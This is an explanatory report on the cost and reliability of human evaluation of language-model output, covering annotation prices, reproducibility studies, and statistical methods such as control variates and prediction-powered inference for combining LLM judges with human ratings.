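A company that spends millions of dollars training a model can easily afford $21,000. The delay is a bigger problem, especially if developers have to choose a candidate before they can start on the next one.

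These 1,300 hours cover a single task or an overall average. To detect the same difference on each of 50 tasks, the developer would need about 65,000 hours and just over $1 million.

### What people charge

The price of a judgment depends mostly on who can make it. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) paid a crowd worker about $0.15 to rate a short summary and about $0.40 to correct one. Chiang and Lee paid a teacher $140 to rate 200 stories, or $0.70 per story, whereas the best language model available to them through a paid service cost less than $5 for the whole set.

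The last column of the table shows what 15,660 judgments would cost at each price. The oncologist's figure assumes five minutes per judgment.

| Source | Work | Price | 15,660 judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chaganty and colleagues, 2018 | Rating a short summary | $0.15 | $2,300 |
| Chaganty and colleagues, 2018 | Correcting a short summary | $0.40 | $6,300 |
| Chiang and Lee, 2023 | A teacher's ratings of a story | $0.70 | $11,000 |
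| Min and colleagues, 2023 | Checking the facts in a biography | $4 | $63,000 |
| Unell and colleagues, 2026 | An oncologist's time | Up to $500 an hour | Up to $650,000 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 | An expert's review of professional work | $86 | $1.3 million |

These prices are for different kinds of work, so they don't show that annotation in general has become more expensive. But as models take on harder tasks, developers need annotators who charge more and take longer. An oncologist, for example, would probably need more than five minutes.

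### Automatic scores for daily choices, people for major versions

Developers usually respond by using automatic scores for everyday decisions and human evaluation for important ones. Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models describes this approach. To choose among variants within each round of training, the developers first looked at scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They later had people evaluate the major versions.

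Chiang and Lee recommend a similar division, using a language model to judge output during development and people to judge it before release. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that automatic scores could produce a shortlist for people to judge. If a program narrowed the 20 candidates to two, the human comparison would take about 130 hours instead of 1,300.

When developers use an automatic metric to choose which versions people evaluate, they may discard a good version that it scores too low. If they make many small choices with the same metric, they may also improve the score without improving the text. Chaganty and colleagues describe a summarisation contest in which developers tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores matched those of summaries written by people, but human judges rated the systems hardly any better than before. A human check of the final version can reveal this problem,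 but by then the developers may have spent months on changes that did not improve the text.

### Whether a repeated study gives the same answer

When a new version gets a different score, the developer needs to know whether the model changed or the annotators did. The ReproHum project set out to learn what makes human evaluations repeatable by having several laboratories rerun published studies. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how few studies they could use:

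- They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants.
- They kept 116, leaving out papers with no new human evaluation and studies that needed doctors or would cost over $2,000 to repeat.
- They could have repeated fewer than 5% of these from public information alone.
- They emailed the authors and got replies for 39% of the papers.
- They received enough information to continue with only 20 papers.
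- They chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five.

Many authors had been graduate students who had since moved on and hadn't kept their files. In 59 of the 116 papers, the number of participants was unclear. A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), lists some of the flaws, including errors in scripts and researchers interfering while an experiment was running. It also reviews earlier attempts to repeat human evaluations, none of which reproduced the original study's full ranking of systems.

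A company that repeats its own study can avoid many of these problems by keeping good records, but it can't avoid changes in the participants. When Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser repeated a study of fluency in *ReproHum #0927-03*, they had no access to the original participants and couldn't reproduce the original results.

The researchers then changed the project's plan, and they now correct and standardise each experiment before two laboratories repeat it. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six experiments. The table shows how many pairs of systems kept their order from the original study.

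| What people judged | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- |
| How informative summaries in another language were | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning (two repeats) | 6 of 6 both times |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 3 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries of long documents (two repeats) | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 |
| Whether sentences in a new style kept their meaning | 6 of 15 |
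| Whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats ranked all the systems in the same order as the original studies. The study of definitions had one of the worst results. In the original, both evaluators found errors in 16% of one system's definitions, the lowest share of the three systems, but in the repeat that system had the highest share, at 57%. Language models given the same instructions ranked the systems in the same order as the original evaluators, so the two new evaluators may have been unusual.

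Across all 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues also found that scores tended to be more repeatable when more people took part and when they chose from only a few possible answers. In the two least repeatable studies, people had to count things, such as redundancies. Many of the studies differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature mattered most.

Scores can also shift when the order stays the same. In the study of children's stories, people rated readability from 1 to 5.

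| Questions and answers | Original study | Repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference set | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| New system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 3.14 |

Both groups ranked the three in the same order, but the second group was stricter. Comparing the first group's score for the new system (4.71) with the second group's score for the reference set (4.38) would make the system seem better than the reference. Developers therefore can't safely save money by comparing new ratings with stored ones from other people. The new annotators also have to judge some of the old version's outputs, as they do in any pairwise comparison.

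### EuroExec and its 47 experts

Keeping the same annotators is hardest when they are experts. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested six models on decisions European managers have to make. Their company, Sovrano AI, recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work. In one, the head of a German supermarket chain has to choose between three growth plans without taking on too much debt. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do, such as estimate costs or explain why the other plans are worse.

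The experts used automatic scores while they wrote. One language model answered each draft question and another graded the answer. If the answer met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the expert had to revise the question or the checklist. Revising took about 30 attempts per question.

Two experts independently graded each final answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5, went through the checklist, and ranked all six answers. Each expert spent about five hours per question, and the grading took over 4,000 hours in total.

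An answer counted as solving a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 and met at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 questions, the experts who wrote them also wrote an ideal answer, which other experts graded alongside the models' answers.

| Who answered | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, 33 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | – | 92.4% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% |
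| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% |

The fair comparison is between 92.4% and 39.4%, since both figures come from the same questions. Even this gap probably overstates the experts' advantage, because the people who wrote the ideal answers also wrote the checklists and revised the questions until a language model did badly on them.

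Experts often disagreed about the same answer. The correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.29 for quality, though it was 0.52 for the checklists. Averaged over hundreds of questions, however, the scores gave a clear ranking of the models. Arnal and colleagues calculate that 150 questions would have been more than enough to produce that ranking, which would have cut the grading to about 1,500 hours. Comparing models closer in quality would take more questions.

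Grading a seventh model at the same pace would take about 690 hours for all 413 questions, or 250 hours for 150 questions. Ranking it against the other six would take longer, because the experts would have to reread the earlier answers.

The company also has to keep its experts, who worked part-time for a monthly stipend and could leave at any time. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that as the company loses access to them, adding newer models becomes less and less feasible without repeating the full study. A new group of experts would also produce different numbers. The study appeared in August 2026, and by November Epoch AI was already testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

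The questions and checklists can be reused after the experts leave, with a language model grading new answers. When Arnal and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek v4-Pro, it ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, on both quality and the checklist. But it scored the best model higher on quality than the experts did and the worst model lower, and the researchers conclude that it can't replace human judgment. The correct order may still be enough for a developer who only wants to know roughly where a new model ranks.

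## How far automatic scores can reduce the human sample

A developer can use automatic scores to replace human judgments or to supplement them. If a language model judges every output and the developer reports only its scores, any bias in the model will bias the result. The developer can instead have people judge a sample of the outputs and use the model's scores on the rest to make the estimate more precise. The human judgments can then be used to correct the model's bias, but people have to keep providing them.

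### Replacing annotators with a language model

The case for replacing human raters with language models goes back to two studies from 2023. Chiang and Lee found that a language model, like the English teachers they hired, preferred stories by people to stories by GPT-2. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Its choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another, but they could depend on which answer came first.

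An automatic judge that agrees with people on 80% of comparisons can still be badly wrong about which model they prefer. Suppose people are evenly split between an old model and a new one, and the judge disagrees with them on 20% of comparisons. If its errors favour each model equally often, it will correctly report a tie. If they all favour the new model, it will report a 70% win rate for that model.

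Many researchers who use an LLM judge don't compare it with people. Yang and colleagues found that 46% of the NLG papers from 2025 used an LLM judge, but only 16% compared the judge with people. Over the six years they studied, 433 papers used both an LLM judge and human evaluation, and 179 of these reported no comparison. In about three quarters of the 179, the judge and the people had assessed at least one of the same criteria, so a comparison was probably possible.

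When researchers compared automatic judges with human ratings, the results depended on the criterion. Yang and colleagues collected these results by hand from 70 papers. The median correlation between judges and people was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with a wide spread. Current models differ little in fluency, so a low correlation doesn't always mean that the judge is bad.

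The share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% as LLM judges spread. Yet Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, after adjusting for year, task and conference (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41). Perhaps researchers who evaluate thoroughly tend to use both. This finding doesn't rule out that LLM judges replaced some human evaluation, because nobody knows how many of these researchers would have hired more people without an LLM judge.

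*ALTRA-TEST*, by Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), proposes a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test needs a set of items, each labelled by at least three people. A program repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much disagreement rises. By default, the model passes if the rise is no more than 10%, with an allowance for sampling error. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60 for the human labels alone, it must be at least 0.56 with the model's labels included.

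Omar and colleagues tested 18 models for agreement with people on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each used the best of five ways of prompting. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because some prompts will have come out best by luck. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset. Because the test only measures agreement, a model can pass by making the same mistakes as people.

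Passing doesn't mean that the model can replace a large group of people, because a single model repeats its own errors, while different people's errors partly cancel. Using many models has limited benefit because they tend to make similar errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label items from three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people who chose it. The 32 models came about as close to the human shares as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. They projected that an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4 to 4.0 people. These tasks involve classifying existing sentences, so the numbers may differ for judging generated text.

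### Correcting a human average with a metric

Chaganty and colleagues proposed using a metric to adjust the average human rating from a sample. Suppose a metric scores all 10,000 of a system's summaries, with an average of 70. People rate a random sample of 200, with an average of 80. The metric's average for those 200 is 72, so the sample is probably slightly better than the full set. If human ratings tend to rise by half a point for each extra point from the metric, the human average is lowered by one point, to 79.

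This estimate is unbiased even if the metric is poor. The metric's average will be too high in some random samples and too low in others, so the corrections average out to zero over many samples. If the metric's scores were unrelated to people's ratings, the researchers would make no correction.

Statisticians call this method control variates. To write it as a formula, let *y* be a person's rating and let *g* be the metric's score, rescaled so that over all outputs it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

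estimate = average of (*y* − α*g*) over the outputs that people judged

Here α is the covariance between *g* and the average rating that each text would get from an unlimited number of annotators. The saving follows in four steps:

1. Call the variance of ratings between texts *F* and the variance between annotators on the same text *A*. Without the metric, the average of *n* ratings of different texts has a variance of (*F* + *A*)/*n*.
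2. Subtracting α*g* reduces the variance between texts from *F* to *F* − 2α² + α², which is *F* − α².
3. If ρ is the correlation between the metric and the texts' average ratings, then α² = ρ²*F*. The variance of the estimate is therefore (*F*(1 − ρ²) + *A*)/*n*.
4. Dividing the variance in step 1 by the variance in step 3, and writing γ for *A*/*F*, gives the saving factor.

saving factor = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

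A factor of 2 means that researchers need half as many human judgments for the same precision. The symbol γ stands for how much annotators disagree about the same text, relative to how much the texts differ in quality. If γ is 1 and ρ is 0.8, the factor is 2/1.36, or 1.47. If γ stays at 1, even a perfect metric (ρ = 1) gives only a factor of 2. That metric would show exactly how the texts differ in quality, but researchers would still need noisy human ratings to learn how good the texts are on the human scale.

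The share of judgments saved is ρ²/(1 + γ).

| Correlation (ρ) | Annotators agree perfectly (γ = 0) | γ = 0.36 | γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 47% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 74% | 50% |

Chaganty and colleagues measured γ for several kinds of judgment on news summaries. It was 1.23 for fluency ratings and 1.00 for ratings of overall quality, but only 0.36 when annotators corrected the summaries and the researchers counted the edits. An automatic metric can therefore reduce the human sample more when annotators post-edit, but post-editing costs more per summary and measures something slightly different.

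With the metrics available in 2018, the method saved only 7% to 13% of the judgments, so a study that needed 783 would still have needed about 680 to 730. The metrics were the main weakness. In a test on question answering, 56% of the systems' distinct answers were correct but got less than half marks from ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric. One was a good definition of onomatopoeia worded differently from the reference. A wrong answer, which said that a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move at "37 to 41 weeks", got full marks because the reference answer contained the same mistake.

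Chaganty and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no other unbiased method using the same ratings and scores can guarantee a lower variance than theirs. Their method also saves no human ratings unless the metric scores many more outputs than people judge, because researchers need to know the metric's average score over the full set.

### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general framework called prediction-powered inference. It combines a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions, and the predictions can come from any source, including an LLM judge. For an average rating, the estimate is:

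estimate = λ × (average score of the unjudged outputs) + average of (human rating − λ × score) over the judged outputs

If λ is 0, the automatic scores have no effect and the estimate is the ordinary human average. If λ is 1, the estimate is the judge's average plus a correction for its average error. For example, if the judge's scores average 82 on the outputs people didn't rate, and people rate the other outputs 5 points lower on average than the judge does, the estimate is 77. Researchers can choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Similar methods exist for win rates and for Bradley–Terry ratings like those Arena uses.

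Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied the framework to comparisons of translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They took six WMT datasets that already had human scores, hid most of those scores, and tried to recover the true difference between each pair of systems. In one test, they replaced the human scores with GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, and the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they combined GEMBA with human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

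The savings were modest, though. The table gives the average share of human annotation that a metric would save on each dataset.

| Translation | Best metric | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

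The best metrics save few human judgments, even though they rank whole systems well. On the English–German data, the metric that saved 15.5% of judgments had a correlation of 0.94 with people's average scores for the systems. But to save judgments, a metric has to predict which system's output people will prefer for each sentence, and by how much, which is much harder than ranking whole systems.

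Having people rate both systems on the same sentences saved more judgments than the best automatic metric on five of the six datasets in Gao and colleagues' analysis. They calculated that using different sentences would raise the variance of the human estimate by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Using the same sentences therefore saves roughly 14% to 64% of the judgments.

The saving in the table is the squared correlation, *R*², between the metric's scores and individual human scores, both taken as differences between two systems. The earlier expression ρ²/(1 + γ) is also a squared correlation with individual ratings, so the two results agree. Squaring any LLM judge's correlation with individual ratings therefore gives a quick estimate of the share of ratings it would save. A correlation of 0.4, like the median for fluency, would save 16%. If people's choices between two models are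 evenly split and a judge matches 80% of them, the correlation is 0.6 and the saving is 36%.

Kim (2026) turned the same relationship into a formula for planning studies in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Suppose a study would need *n*\* human reviews without a judge, and the judge reviews *N* outputs. Solving Kim's equation for the number of human reviews that the study now needs gives:

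*n* = (1 − *R*²) / (1/*n*\* − *R*²/*N*)

In Kim's example, the study would need *n* = 200 human reviews without the judge, and *R*² is 0.7. If the judge reviews 2,000 outputs, 65 human reviews are enough. Having the judge review more outputs hardly helps, because the study always needs at least *n*(1 − *R*²) human reviews, which is 60 here.

An *R*² of 0.7 requires a correlation of 0.84, far above what the translation metrics achieved. Researchers also have to estimate *R*² before the study, usually from a pilot with its own human reviews. If the pilot overestimates *R*², the main study will be too small.

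### Sorting outputs by score before sampling

Researchers can also use the scores earlier, to decide which outputs people should judge. Suppose an automatic judge has scored 1,000 answers and people can check 250. The researchers sort the answers by score, divide them into ten groups of 100, and pick 25 at random from each group. This method, called stratified sampling, prevents the sample from containing too many high-scoring answers by chance. The estimate is an average of human judgments alone, so it remains unbiased however bad the scores are.

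Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared this method with the others in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three datasets of people's preferences between answers, and a fourth in which people had checked whether cited evidence supported the answers of 19 systems. All the human labels already existed, so the researchers could hide them, reveal a quarter, and measure how close each method came to the result from all the labels.

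On the preference datasets, sorting by score reduced the average squared error by 7% to 38%, depending on the dataset and the judge. For many of the 19 question-answering systems, it cut the error by more than half. Chaganty and colleagues' method of correcting the average helped little after sorting. Even with the best possible constant multiplier in each group, which researchers could know only if they had all the human labels, it removed only another 1.00% to 5.27% of the error.

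The two methods overlap because they use the same information. A correction compensates for a sample with unusually high scores, while sorting prevents such a sample. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the sorted sample, which needs no pilot or estimate of λ. With small samples, fewer groups may work better. In one of their tests with 100 labels, the standard design created 40 groups, 30 of which got only two labels each.

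A further step is to have people check fewer outputs where the judge's confidence is high, but this gave erratic results. Across the 19 systems, its effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. One of the worst cases involved answers that the judge rated as almost certainly supported. The rule cut the number of human checks in that group from 25 to five, but people had found only 77% of those answers to be supported.

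A smaller error for each system doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. With 250 labels per system, this rule gave a more accurate estimate for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system in only 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% when every group got its proportional share. With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system as the best in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% with proportional shares.

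### When the judge is no better than the model

Better automatic judges should reduce the number of human labels needed, but developers are often most interested in testing their newest model, which may be better than any judge they have. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels by more than half.

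The reason is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose that:

- every answer is either right or wrong;
- people always label the answers correctly;
- the judge's verdicts are right more than half the time, but no more often than the model's answers.

If the model gets 90% of answers right, a judge can have 90% accuracy by calling every answer right. Such a judge is useless because its verdict never changes. The most informative judge with the same accuracy would flag as wrong all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth would be 0.67, so *R*² would be 0.44 and the judge would save 44% of the human labels.

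In general, if *w* is the model's error rate, the largest possible saving in this case is:

(1 − 2*w*) / (2(1 − *w*))

The largest possible reduction in the human sample is 29% for a model with 70% accuracy and 49% for one with 99% accuracy. It stays below 50% but approaches that figure as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. The reduction with a real judge will usually be smaller, because its errors won't be distributed in the most favorable way.

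The limit doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the model. A developer can arrange this by using a strong judge to test a small model, or by giving the judge information that the model didn't have, such as the doctors' criteria in HealthBench.

Preferences have no correct answer against which to measure the judge's accuracy. Disagreement among people sets the limit instead. However good the judge is, *R*² can't exceed 1/(1 + γ), so when γ is 1, automatic scores can reduce the human sample by at most half.

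### A separate correction for each task

All these methods correct the judge's bias only for the kinds of output that people have checked. Suppose a new model wins 55% of comparisons on both news summaries and medical advice according to the judge, and people confirm this rate on a sample of the summaries. If the new model's medical advice is more confident than the old model's, and the judge gives confident answers higher scores, the true win rate on medical advice might be 48%, and the sample of summaries would not show the error.

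Language models' agreement with human judges can vary widely depending on what they are judging. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same conversations. In the Egyptian Arabic study, the language models gave high scores to the wrong variety of Arabic. A developer who had validated them only on English–German translations would have had no warning of this.

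An overall average needs only one human-scored sample drawn from all the tasks, because only the judge's average bias matters, but a claim about each task requires people to score a sample from each one. The table shows both cases for the example of 50 tasks and a true win rate of 55%, without a correction for multiple tests. Its figures hold if the judge scores far more outputs than people do and is equally good on every task.

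| *R*² between judge and people | Human judgments for the average | Human judgments for all 50 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no help from the judge) | 783 | 39,150 |
| 0.15 (about the best English–German metric) | 666 | 33,300 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 19,600 |
| 0.7 | 235 | 11,750 |

A good automatic judge reduces the number of human judgments by the same share in both columns, so claims about every task still need 50 times as many as a claim about the average. If the judge is better on some tasks than on others, researchers can reduce the sample for the average a little further by assigning more human reviews to the tasks where the judge is weak. In Kim's example, *R*² is 0.8 for one kind of judgment and 0.3 for another. For the combined average, 94 reviews match the precision of 200 human reviews without the judge, with 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. By the same formula, reaching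 that precision for each kind separately would take about 59 and 159 reviews, or 218 in total.

Spreading a small budget over many tasks also makes the corrections unreliable. In simulations with 20 human judgments, Gao and colleagues found that the usual test for prediction-powered inference detected a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which recalculates the result after randomly reversing the sign of the differences, kept the rate at about 5%. Even with this test, the 16 judgments per task that are enough for an average would give only a rough estimate of the judge's bias on any one task.

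Researchers could use partial pooling to estimate the judge's bias from similar tasks, but as with win rates, this would work worst for unusual tasks.

A developer who wants to replace people altogether also has to validate the judge on each task. Omar and colleagues found that 100 or so items, each with at least three human labels, are often enough for their test. That makes about 300 labels per task, or 15,000 for 50 tasks. These labels would show on which tasks the judge agrees with people about as well as another person would. The developer would still need people to judge the other tasks.
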